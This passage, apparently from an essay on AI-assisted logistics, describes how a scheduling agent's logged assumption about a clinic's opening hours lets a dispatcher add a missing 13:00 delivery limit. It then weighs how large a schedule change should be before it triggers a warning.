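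Nobody had told the firm about the clinic's 13:00 limit on deliveries, because the firm had always delivered in the morning. The opening hours in the model were correct, but this constraint was missing. In the log, the agent explains that it scheduled the late delivery because the clinic is open until 17:00, which at least shows the dispatcher which assumption to correct. She adds the 13:00 limit, and the agent sends the van to the clinic straight after it collects the load. In the simulation, the van now returns at 17:00, exactly at the nine-hour limit.

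The dispatcher might have spotted the problem without the warning, but only by questioning one plausible time in a long list of stops. A language model reading the plan might or might not have raised the question of who signs for medicines.

The comparison would not have helped if the clinic had been a new customer. Its usefulness also depends on how large a difference triggers a warning. On a day with a breakdown, many stops move by half an hour or more, so a firm that flagged every such change would make the clinic's warning hard to spot among the harmless ones. If the firm flagged only changes of five hours or more, it would miss the clinic.
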